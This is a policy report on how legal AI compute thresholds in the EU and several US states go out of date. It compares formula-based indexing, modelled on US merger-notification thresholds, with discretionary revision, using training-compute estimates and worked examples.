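# Automatic indexing versus discretionary revision of AI compute thresholds

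## What compute thresholds are and why they go out of date

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, above which an AI model or its developer is subject to additional legal duties. The European Union has set one at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California, New York and Illinois have chosen 10^26, ten times as much. These numbers are fixed, but developers train larger models every year and also learn to reach the same performance with less computation, so the thresholds eventually stop matching the models that legislators had in mind. Legislators can let a formula adjust a threshold with no new decision on its level (indexing), or leave the change to officials who weigh the evidence each time (discretionary revision). In both cases, they must also decide whether the threshold may move in only one direction or in both.

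### Counting training compute

An AI model consists of a very large set of numerical values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters step by step to improve the output. Training compute is the total number of operations in that process. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures a total, not a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with one Nvidia A100 chip, which at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A developer would need about 53,000 such chips to reach the EU threshold in a week, and more in practice, because chips in real training runs do not reach their rated speed.

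For language models there is a shortcut. The training text enters the computer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model forward, and about four more to work out the adjustments. This gives the estimate

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of such models, counts only the active parameters.

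Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates its training compute from the parameter count and the size of the dataset, and the result implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. With those inputs the calculation runs:

- 6 × 405 billion parameters = 2.43 × 10^12 FLOP per token
- 2.43 × 10^12 FLOP × 15.6 × 10^12 tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

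The model therefore lies at nearly four times the EU threshold and at a little over a third of the American ones.

A developer can also calculate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For one training stage, the *Thomson* developers multiplied 16 chips by 10,674 seconds, a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilization of 30% to get 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. For their largest model, the total for all stages was about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. It would have been 7.1 × 10^23 even if every chip had run at peak speed throughout, so they could place the model below the EU threshold without settling the details of the method.

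There is less agreement on which compute to count. After the main training run ("pre-training"), developers improve a model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good answers. A recital of the EU AI Act counts the compute used for these steps and for generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that downstream developers fine-tune models too often for anyone to keep measuring it. The second reason holds only while the later steps use little compute, and developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training.

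### Why legislators use compute

Scaling laws are regular relationships that researchers have found between training compute and a model's prediction error. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and more capable models can do more harm in the wrong hands and have more people depending on them. This link to risk is the substantive reason for using compute as the metric, but the practical reasons probably matter as much. A developer can calculate training compute easily and estimate it before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing how the model works. By contrast, developers can test capabilities only once they have a model, and count users only after releasing it. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts small firms.

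Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk. Some models may be harmless despite high training compute, or harmful despite little. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention and requires the developer to examine it. The results of that examination should then determine which precautions follow. Their paper is partly a response to Hooker (2024), who doubted that compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that better methods weaken the link between a given amount of compute and a given level of risk, but they expect this to happen gradually.

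A threshold that misses a dangerous model is a more serious error than one that captures a harmless model. The dangerous model may not be evaluated, whereas the harmless model's developer only has to pay for an evaluation that finds little.

### The thresholds in current laws

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so is classed as having systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to this class by decision, and can amend the threshold through a delegated act.

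The three American states set their thresholds at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the figure used in a 2023 federal executive order that has since been revoked. All three count the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward the total.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold to publish a transparency report when it releases the model and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

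New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), imposes largely the same duties but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois' SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows the same pattern and also requires developers above the revenue threshold to have a yearly audit by an independent third party.

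California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's and Illinois' take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois' framework and audit duties do not apply until 2028. If current trends continue, the 10^26 FLOP threshold will by then cover a quite different range of models than it did when California adopted it.

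### Training runs grow past the number

Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, its regularly updated dashboard, that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Heim and Koessler reported growth of about fourfold a year since 2010. At these rates, the compute used in the largest training runs increases tenfold in roughly 17 to 20 months.

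Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU threshold. The largest training run Epoch lists is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the EU threshold and five times the American ones. There may be larger runs, because leading developers now publish few details of their training.

Epoch's last published full count, from mid-2025, lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Two had estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch could not rule out that they had crossed it.

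Only nine of the 33 models have a compute estimate that Epoch labels high-precision. For many of the others, Epoch estimated compute from test scores, using models of known compute as a guide. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU threshold, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. This is a problem for regulators and researchers who want to know how many models a new threshold would catch, but not for developers, who have their own records.

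The number of models will rise much faster than the number of leading companies. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published on May 30, 2025, projects how many notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP. It first projects the largest training run of each year from investment, hardware prices and the length of the run. Then it spreads the other models of that year below this maximum, following the pattern of 2010 to 2024. If past trends continue, the total goes from 10 models by 2026 to about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Two further scenarios mark the plausible extremes:

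| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | about 80 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Even in the conservative scenario, the count grows sixfold in three years. In the median scenario, 10^26 FLOP is the largest scale of training in 2025 but an average one by 2030.

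These totals are an imperfect measure of a regulator's workload. Epoch includes only models that are publicly known and notable by its own criteria, which makes the projection too low for thresholds far below the largest runs. It also leaves out new versions built on an existing training run. The American laws place their main duties on developers with large revenues, and the number of such developers can stay small even as they release many models. Epoch lists forecasting the number of developers as future work.

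Falling hardware prices, like growing budgets, push more firms above a fixed threshold. According to Epoch's dashboard, chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued for five years, the hardware cost of a fixed number of operations would fall to about a seventh of its current level.

### Capable models stay below the number

The other change reduces a threshold's coverage. As developers find better architectures, data and training recipes, they need less compute to reach a level of performance that once took 10^26 FLOP. Estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, according to Epoch. Taken at face value, these rates mean that a model with the performance of today's 10^26 FLOP run would fall under the EU threshold in less than a year and a half at the fastest, or almost four years at the slowest.

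Grok 4's performance hints at how much training methods matter. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the model's developer pre-trained it on more data than any other model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements the other companies had made. This is weak evidence because it is one case and the explanation is only a suspicion, but it fits the heavy spending on experiments with training methods that the same article describes.

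California's legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

So a fixed threshold can become too low and too high at once. It covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional, while models trained with less compute than the threshold reach the capability it originally stood for. Heim and Koessler see efficiency gains as a reason to lower a threshold, and the growing burden on less well-resourced developers as a reason to raise it. They say evidence that the models it covers pose little risk would also be a reason to raise it.

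### Computation spent on answering

Training compute is also a weaker indicator of capability than it was when the EU and the US government first chose their thresholds. Running a trained model to produce an answer, called inference, also uses computation. Developers have found that a model gives better answers on hard problems if it works through a long chain of intermediate steps, or produces many attempts and selects among them. Two systems with the same training compute can therefore perform quite differently, depending on how much computation they use for each answer.

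*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the regulation of inference, points out that neither the EU threshold nor that of the revoked executive order counts the computation a model uses to answer users' questions after release. The EU total does include computation for synthetic data, which a developer often produces by running another model, but that work happens before release and serves to improve the model. Raising or lowering a threshold does not change which computation it counts.

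The paper also discusses four ways, listed by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a model with frontier capabilities below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand a model it already has, or use unusually large amounts of compute for inference. The last needs no additional training. That qualifies Heim and Koessler's claim that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent, which rests on the idea that a developer who cuts training compute will generally get a weaker model.

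Heavy use of inference has already affected how training compute is estimated. Epoch declined to estimate it from test scores for o1 and o3, two OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer, because this use of inference may have changed the relationship between training compute and scores. Epoch still placed both models above 10^25 FLOP, based on evidence such as the models they probably build on and the hardware OpenAI had available, but marked the judgment as speculative.

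## What an adjustment is meant to hold constant

A fixed threshold becomes too low as training runs grow and too high as methods improve, so an official told only to keep the number current cannot tell which way to move it. The legislator first has to say what the adjustment should hold constant. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, ties a threshold's level to the policy's purpose, meaning the models it targets and the costs it imposes. That purpose matters just as much when the number changes later. Laws, bills and the literature contain four candidates for what to hold constant.

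### Four possible aims

An adjustment could hold constant the level of capability or risk at which the duties begin. The threshold would then be the compute a developer needs, with current methods, to match a model trained at the original threshold in the original year, and it would fall as methods improve. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, took this approach. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the May 2024 text covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024.

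*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Both depend on who uses a model and how well other people can defend themselves, so holding capability constant holds risk constant only while those conditions stay the same.

Legislators can instead hold constant the distance from the most advanced models, so that the law covers the leading models of the day, whatever they can do. The reason for doing so is that a model that goes beyond all earlier ones may have abilities nobody has tested. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, which summarizes their conclusions from a series of workshops, Toner and Fist distinguish a "thin" frontier of models with unprecedented capabilities or scale from a "thicker" one that includes some models behind them.

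*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also describes a definition that would cover models regulators do not yet understand. A model would leave the class once regulators knew its capabilities and risks well enough. US law treats chemicals in a similar way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the country, and any substance missing from the list counts as new and needs a license. A threshold at a constant distance from the frontier is easier to apply, but it stops covering a model when larger ones appear, even if nobody has studied the older model.

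An adjustment can also hold constant the number of models or developers the law covers, and with it the regulator's workload. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, objects that legislators meant to capture a handful of models and will soon capture a couple of hundred. Maldonado wants the category to stay small and its definition to follow the capabilities that create catastrophic risk, but these goals can conflict. If forty models can do what only five could before, a definition by capability covers all forty, so limiting the category to five would leave out 35 equally dangerous models. A government in that position could also leave the threshold alone and give the regulator more staff.

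The last candidate is the burden of the duties relative to a developer's means. Training compute roughly indicates a developer's wealth. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, and an estimate of $70 million to $290 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. As chips get cheaper, startups and universities can afford to train models above a fixed threshold but, as Heim and Koessler point out, a model of a given size does not become any safer. A regulator who raises the threshold to exempt these developers therefore accepts more risk for society.

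The final version of SB 1047 had this aim. Its compute threshold applied only if the computation also cost more than $100 million, which kept cheaper models out. The May text had instead joined its two tests with "or", which brought additional models in. Within a few months, the drafters' concern had shifted from covering too little to covering too much.

### Three years from 10^25 FLOP

A worked example shows how much the threshold would differ under these aims. It starts from the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and covers three years, assuming that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and the largest training runs grow fivefold a year. These rates are not forecasts.

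- Holding capability constant: 10^25 ÷ 3^3 = 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP
- Holding the distance from the largest run constant: 10^25 × 5^3 = 10^25 × 125 = 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP

The higher number is about 3,400 times the lower one (27 × 125 = 3,375). The largest run's effective compute (its training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the starting year) grows by the same factor. A model just below the higher threshold would be about as capable as one trained with 3.4 × 10^28 FLOP using the starting year's methods. The original threshold was 10^25 FLOP.

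Even at slower growth rates, the two thresholds would end up 1,000 to 2,000 times apart after three years. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, training compute grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024, and better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Over three years at those rates, compute would grow by a factor of 64 to 125 and efficiency by a factor of 16.

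If chips performed 1.5 times as many operations per dollar each year, a threshold meant to hold the cost of training constant would rise to about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. There is no comparable rate for a threshold meant to hold the number of models above it constant. If developers released the same number of models every year, with the same spread below the largest run, that threshold would need the same 125-fold increase as one kept at a constant distance from the largest run. It would have to rise further if more developers began to train large models.

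A threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP corresponds to the original level of capability only for models trained with the methods of the third year. If a regulator replaced the old number with this one, the law would also cover a model trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP in the starting year, even though that model never came close to the original level. A falling threshold should therefore apply according to the date of training. Even then it would cover many models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* already counted more than 200 above 10^23 FLOP, compared with two in 2017.

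### Two hard cases

Suppose the largest training run in the starting year took 10^26 FLOP and the threshold began at one tenth of that, 10^25 FLOP. Three years later, the regulator faces two models. The first dates from the starting year, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and is as dangerous as it was at release. The second is new and matches the previous year's best model with a third of that model's compute. It took about 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is small compared with the largest run, now at 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP.

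| What stays constant | Threshold after three years (FLOP) | Does it cover the old model? | Does it cover the small new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.7 × 10^23 for new models | Yes | Yes |
| Distance from the largest run | 1.25 × 10^27 | No | No |
| Number of models a year | 1.25 × 10^27 or more | No | No |
| Cost of training | 3.4 × 10^25 | Only at the prices of its training date | Yes |

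If the adjustment holds distance or number constant, the old model stops being covered even though it has not changed. Under the EU rules, its developer would no longer have to report serious incidents or protect the model against theft, even if as many people used it as before. If the adjustment holds cost constant, the outcome depends on which year's prices the regulator uses. The final text of SB 1047 used market prices at the start of training, so falling prices would not have removed a model from coverage.

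The small new model is harder to judge. It matches the most capable model of a year earlier, and the regulator will have examined those capabilities in that larger model, which is a reason to leave the new one out. But the new model may come from a different developer with weaker safeguards, and evaluating one company's model does little to check another's precautions. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that openly released models may warrant a lower threshold for some duties, because other people can train them further and nobody can take them back.

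Such a model may also need less than the third of the compute that the example assumes. Maldonado points to several ways to reproduce much of a large model's behavior at a fraction of its cost, including distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A cost test could then miss the small model as well.

### How far from the frontier

If the distance is to stay constant, someone still has to choose it. Heim and Koessler divided models into three tiers, with figures for 2024:

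- Above the frontier (10^26 to 10^27 FLOP). These are the most important models to include, because their dangerous capabilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict. A threshold that covers only this tier affects few developers but may miss risky models.
- At the frontier (10^25 to 10^26 FLOP). These models may already show warning signs of some dangerous capabilities. Developers may report that their models are safe, but governments may want to verify this.
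- Below the frontier (10^24 to 10^25 FLOP). Including these models creates a large margin of safety, with the greatest chance of burdening developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

The 2023 US executive order covered only models above the frontier, while the EU also covered those at the frontier. The thresholds have not changed since, but training runs have grown. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the tiers have moved up by one order of magnitude. The American states' threshold of 10^26 is now at the lower edge of the frontier tier, and the EU's 10^25 is at the lower edge of the tier below it. The EU therefore now covers a tier whose inclusion Heim and Koessler described as a very cautious approach, though it never decided to do so.

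### What the AI Act compares models with

Under Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models on record. Heim and Koessler read this as referring to the models at and above the frontier at any given time. If the legislators had meant the leading models of a particular date, such as the day the Act entered into force, they would have named the date for legal certainty. The 10^25 FLOP threshold, which only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, therefore has to move with the frontier.

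Other drafters have removed the ambiguity. Koessler and colleagues note that an official British definition of frontier AI from 2023 referred to "today's most advanced models", and that a 2024 version dropped only the word "today's". They take this to mean that the frontier changes as models improve.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, also assume that the models in the set will change. The European Commission's research centre published their study without adopting its views. They propose scoring models on several standard tests. The threshold would fall between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the best of the rest. The regulator would update it every six months, so older models could lose their status. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider lowering the threshold counter-intuitive because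 capabilities keep improving.

That conclusion does not carry over directly to compute. If better methods rather than larger runs produced the improvement, the required score could rise while the compute needed to reach it stayed the same. Hobbhahn and colleagues also let the enforcement authority choose the reference model, and they use OpenAI's GPT-4o only as an example. So even if the set of models changes, officials still have to decide how many models it includes.

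Other provisions fit better with holding a level of danger constant. Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk by reference to a model's reach in the EU market and its negative effects on public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. A model can have such effects however it ranks against other models. But the definition also limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models.

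The grounds for changing the threshold are mixed too. Article 51(3) of the AI Act and *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, both mention algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency. If the threshold is meant to hold capability constant, algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it. Better hardware does not change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do, and Heim and Koessler suspect that the legislators may have misunderstood this. They would consider hardware only because it allows more developers to reach the threshold. They also criticize the Act's guidance for omitting better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in society that make a given model more or less dangerous, both of which they consider crucial.

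Heim and Koessler's reading fits the wording of Article 3(64) and the requirement in Article 51(3) that the thresholds "reflect the state of the art". It remains an interpretation, and neither provision fixes a distance. The recital also lets a provider whose model the Commission has designated as having systemic risk ask for a reassessment of whether the model still presents such a risk. That could release an old model that has become harmless without moving the threshold for all the others.

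### Whether danger depends on rank

The objection to any moving class is that a model does not become less dangerous when a larger one appears. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after its competitors have overtaken it. Toner and Fist describe a definition that would meet this objection by covering every model above a certain level of risk. They see its appeal, since the possibility of severe harm is the reason for regulating these models, but they prefer a class that moves with the leading models. Over time, a fixed level of risk would include models far behind the state of the art, which is not what people normally mean by "frontier".

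Regulators in other industries set fixed limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. The limit for an old plant stays the same when a more dangerous one opens.

Heim and Koessler reply that society may have adapted in the meantime. People may have learned to manage a model's risks, and defenders can use AI as well as attackers, for example in cybersecurity. The pace of efficiency gains is therefore only an upper limit on how quickly a threshold may need to fall. The threshold could fall more slowly, stay the same, or even rise. In the three-year example, 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would be the lowest value that efficiency gains could justify, rather than the value to expect. Legislators who chose a low threshold because they did not know which models were dangerous could also raise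 it as they learned more.

This reply depends on facts about society that can't be inferred from the size of the latest training run. Defenses take time and money to build. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that attackers may become more numerous or more willing to use AI, and that a threshold below the frontier could be warranted if society does not keep pace. Their argument supports checking whether defenses exist before lifting the requirements on an old model much more than it supports lifting them automatically.

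An old model that anyone can download and modify may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one behind a company's safeguards. The argument that older models add little danger because attackers would use the best one available therefore holds only if the better model is as easy to obtain and no better guarded.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the duties are for. Toner and Fist favor pairing the moving class with duties that give the government information about new models, such as registration, training compute and test results. A regulator learns little from another report on a model it has known for three years. But security against theft and measures against misuse are useful for as long as a model can do harm. The EU attaches both kinds of duty to the same threshold, so an adjustment that suits one may not suit the other. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*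 mentions the alternative of setting several thresholds, each with different duties.

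## Indexing a threshold set in money: merger notification and training cost

Once legislators have chosen what to hold constant, they can tie the threshold to a statistic and update it by formula. US merger law has done this since 2005. Companies must notify the government of a large merger or acquisition and wait before closing it, and the dollar threshold for this duty changes every year with the size of the economy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) calculates the new figure but has no discretion over it. Some legislators have tried to set AI thresholds in dollars too.

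### How the merger thresholds move

The duty to notify comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. It gives the two agencies time to examine a merger, and to challenge it if necessary, while the companies are still separate. Under amendments from 2000, the FTC must revise the Act's dollar thresholds each year by the change in gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country's residents and companies produce in a year. The formula is

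new threshold = original threshold × (GNP in the latest fiscal year ÷ GNP in the base year).

The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) lists each original amount next to its current value. An original $1 billion is now $2.678 billion, so GNP has grown by a factor of 2.678 since the base year. The main threshold, for the value of the deal, started at $50 million:

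$50 million × 2.678 = $133.9 million

The same factor applies to the Act's other thresholds. A deal worth more than $535.5 million (originally $200 million) requires notification regardless of who the parties are. Multiplying $200 million by 2.678 gives $535.6 million, which differs from the official figure only because 2.678 is rounded. Between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, notification is generally required only if one party has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million.

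Congress took the formula from section 8 of the Clayton Act, which bars a person from serving as a director of two large competitors. According to the text on OpenJurist, a legal website, section 8's thresholds rise or fall each year by the percentage change in GNP, "as determined by the Department of Commerce", since the year ending September 30, 1989. The FTC must publish the new amounts by January 31. Because the base year stays the same, the FTC always starts from the original amount, and rounding errors do not build up.

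The yearly changes are small. The main merger threshold rose from $53.1 million to $56.7 million in 2006, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. In 2026 it rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million, or 5.9%. From 2005 to 2026 it grew about 4.5% a year on average. *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026), from the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that the threshold usually rises except in recessions.

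Foley & Lardner also advise companies checking whether they should have reported an earlier deal to use the thresholds in force at the time. This rule is simple for mergers because a company notifies the agencies once, before closing the deal, and has no continuing duty that a later increase in the threshold could end. But an AI developer has to report incidents and protect a model for as long as it is in use, so an indexed AI threshold also needs a rule for models that already exist when the threshold rises.

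### Why Congress chose an index

Congress left the original threshold of $15 million unchanged for 24 years. *Statement of Albert A. Foer on behalf of the American Antitrust Institute* counts 1,529 merger filings in fiscal year 1991 and 4,642 in 1999. The Federal Trade Commission (2000) told senators that its workload had outgrown its capacity, with about half the staff it had in 1979. Most of the extra work came from a wave of mergers, but the old threshold also required filings for many small deals. In the Senate Commerce Committee hearing *Reauthorization of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)* (2002), Senator Ernest Hollings recalled that Congress "really had in mind large mergers". Maldonado makes much the same complaint about the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

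The Senate bill described in Hatch's *S. 1854, the 21st Century Acquisition Reform and Improvements Act of 2000* (2000) raised the threshold to $50 million, which exempted more than half of the deals that companies had reported in 1999. It also indexed the threshold so that the problem of "an expanding economy outgrowing the statute's monetary threshold" would not recur. An April 2000 House bill, the *Small Business Merger Fee Reduction Act of 2000* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2000), proposed $50 million without indexing.

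The legislators also went back and forth on how often to adjust the threshold. The Congressional Record (2000) for October 19 contains a committee version that adjusted it yearly from 2005 and the substitute the Senate passed that day, which adjusted it every third year. The final law returned to yearly adjustments.

It is less clear why they chose GNP over consumer prices. Neither Hatch nor Senator Patrick Leahy, whose speech on the bill is in the Congressional Record (2000) for October 24, compared the two. The most likely explanation is that section 8 already had a GNP formula and the committee's text referred to it.

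The origin of that formula does not settle the matter either. Michael Boudin, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, supported it before a House subcommittee in 1989, arguing that a million dollars was no longer worth what it had been in 1914, when Congress wrote section 8. His testimony is an exhibit to a court filing, Butler-Arkow's *Declaration of Jessica N. Butler-Arkow in Support of United States' Opposition* (2013). Boudin's argument was about inflation, but the index he endorsed also includes real economic growth. Hatch, too, said that the bill indexed the threshold "for inflation".

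A threshold that follows consumer prices keeps the same purchasing power, while one that follows GNP keeps the same size relative to the economy. The FTC's 2026 notice includes both kinds of adjustment, because the Commission adjusts filing fees by consumer prices. Since 2022 the largest fee has risen by 9.3%, while a $1 billion threshold that follows GNP has risen by 17.4%. If Congress had tied the merger threshold to consumer prices, it would have risen more slowly than the economy, and real growth would have continued to push deals over it.

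Congress also did not tie the threshold to the total value of mergers. Foer noted that the total value of reported mergers rose more than elevenfold between 1991 and 1999. A $15 million threshold that followed this total from 1991 would have passed $165 million by 1999. It would have exempted the most deals during a merger wave, when competition authorities have the most reason to look. A threshold tied to GNP largely avoids this problem because GNP hardly reacts to such waves.

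Foer, whose institute wanted stronger enforcement, made the more basic objection that the 1976 thresholds had been arbitrary from the start and that indexing would preserve the arbitrary choice. He accepted that Congress could reasonably have raised them once and then indexed them if they had been correct. He thought Congress should instead ask how many harmful mergers would no longer have to be notified. He estimated that a proposed increase to $35 million would exempt about 1,700 deals a year from filing, including seven or eight that would have led to successful enforcement action. He would have kept the threshold and reduced the fees and paperwork for small deals.

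The same objection applies to AI. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 FLOP threshold, which the US government adopted when no model on the market had reached it. Indexing can keep such a threshold in proportion to something else, but it is not evidence that the original number was right.

### Why the index works, and how AI compute compares

GNP is an official statistic that the Department of Commerce would publish even if the merger rules did not exist, and the department's statisticians have no stake in how many deals companies report. There is no official statistic for training compute. Epoch AI's estimates are the best-known substitute, but only a minority of those for the largest models are high-precision.

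A government could get better data by building its own series from developers' reports, but the statistic would then exist mainly to set the threshold. Developers and the agency would both have an interest in how the series counted reinforcement learning or synthetic data. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* mentions, about compute thresholds in general, Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. An index built on compute is exposed to the same problem.

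It also matters whether the index and the threshold use the same unit. GNP and the merger threshold are both in dollars, so a fall in the dollar's value affects both. A FLOP threshold indexed to the largest training run would also share a unit with its index. An index of algorithmic efficiency would fit less easily, because researchers have to infer how much less compute a given performance now requires, and the answer depends on how they measure performance.

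GNP also grows slowly, so delays do almost no harm. The 2026 merger thresholds use GNP for the year that ended in September 2025. They took effect in February 2026 and will apply for about a year. By then the data will be almost a year and a half old and, at the average growth rate since 2005, the thresholds will be about 6% out of date. If an agency used the same calendar for a threshold tied to the largest training run, and the largest runs grew fivefold a year, the largest run would be almost twice the size of the one used to set the threshold when it took effect, and about nine times the size when the next threshold replaced it. An AI index would need either much more frequent updates or a forecast, which requires judgment.

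One developer decides the size of the largest training run, and that developer may itself be subject to the threshold. No company can noticeably change GNP by merging with another, so this is probably the most serious difference between the two cases. It affects any threshold pegged to the largest run.

To adjust the merger notification threshold, the FTC only has to divide one published figure by another and multiply the result by an amount in the statute. An agency indexing a compute threshold to algorithmic efficiency would first have to choose an estimate of the efficiency gain. The estimates Epoch reports range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, which compounds to a factor of about 6 or about 149 over three years. An official who chose between them would be exercising the discretion that an index is supposed to remove. The legislature could instead write one estimate into the law, but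 it would have no better evidence for its choice.

### A dollar threshold rises in FLOP terms

A legislator can avoid some of these problems by setting the threshold in money. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, included a $100 million cost test adjusted for inflation. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a state agency could have changed the bill's compute threshold from 2027, but any change to the $100 million beyond the inflation adjustment would have needed a new law. New York's RAISE Act also began with a $100 million floor on compute cost. According to Maldonado, the amendments of March 2026 replaced it with language from California's SB 53, which uses a revenue test.

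A fixed sum of money buys more computation every year. If compute became 30% cheaper each year, $100 million would buy 1 ÷ 0.7^3 ≈ 2.9 times as much after three years. Epoch estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, which means the hardware cost of a given amount of computation has fallen by about 33% a year. At that slightly faster rate, the same sum would buy 1.49^3 ≈ 3.3 times as much after three years.

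An inflation adjustment adds to this effect because it raises the dollar amount as consumer goods become more expensive, even though compute has become cheaper. The last column below assumes general inflation of 3% a year and treats Epoch's rate as a change in current dollars.

| Years | Compute the same sum buys if prices fall 30% a year | At Epoch's rate | At Epoch's rate, with the sum adjusted for inflation |
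|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 8.5 |

A dollar threshold is therefore indexed, in effect, to the price of compute rather than to GNP. Its main advantage is that nobody has to publish an annual figure or decide on a new number. It also suits a legislator who wants to spare developers with small budgets, because a startup stays exempt if it can train a larger model for the same money.

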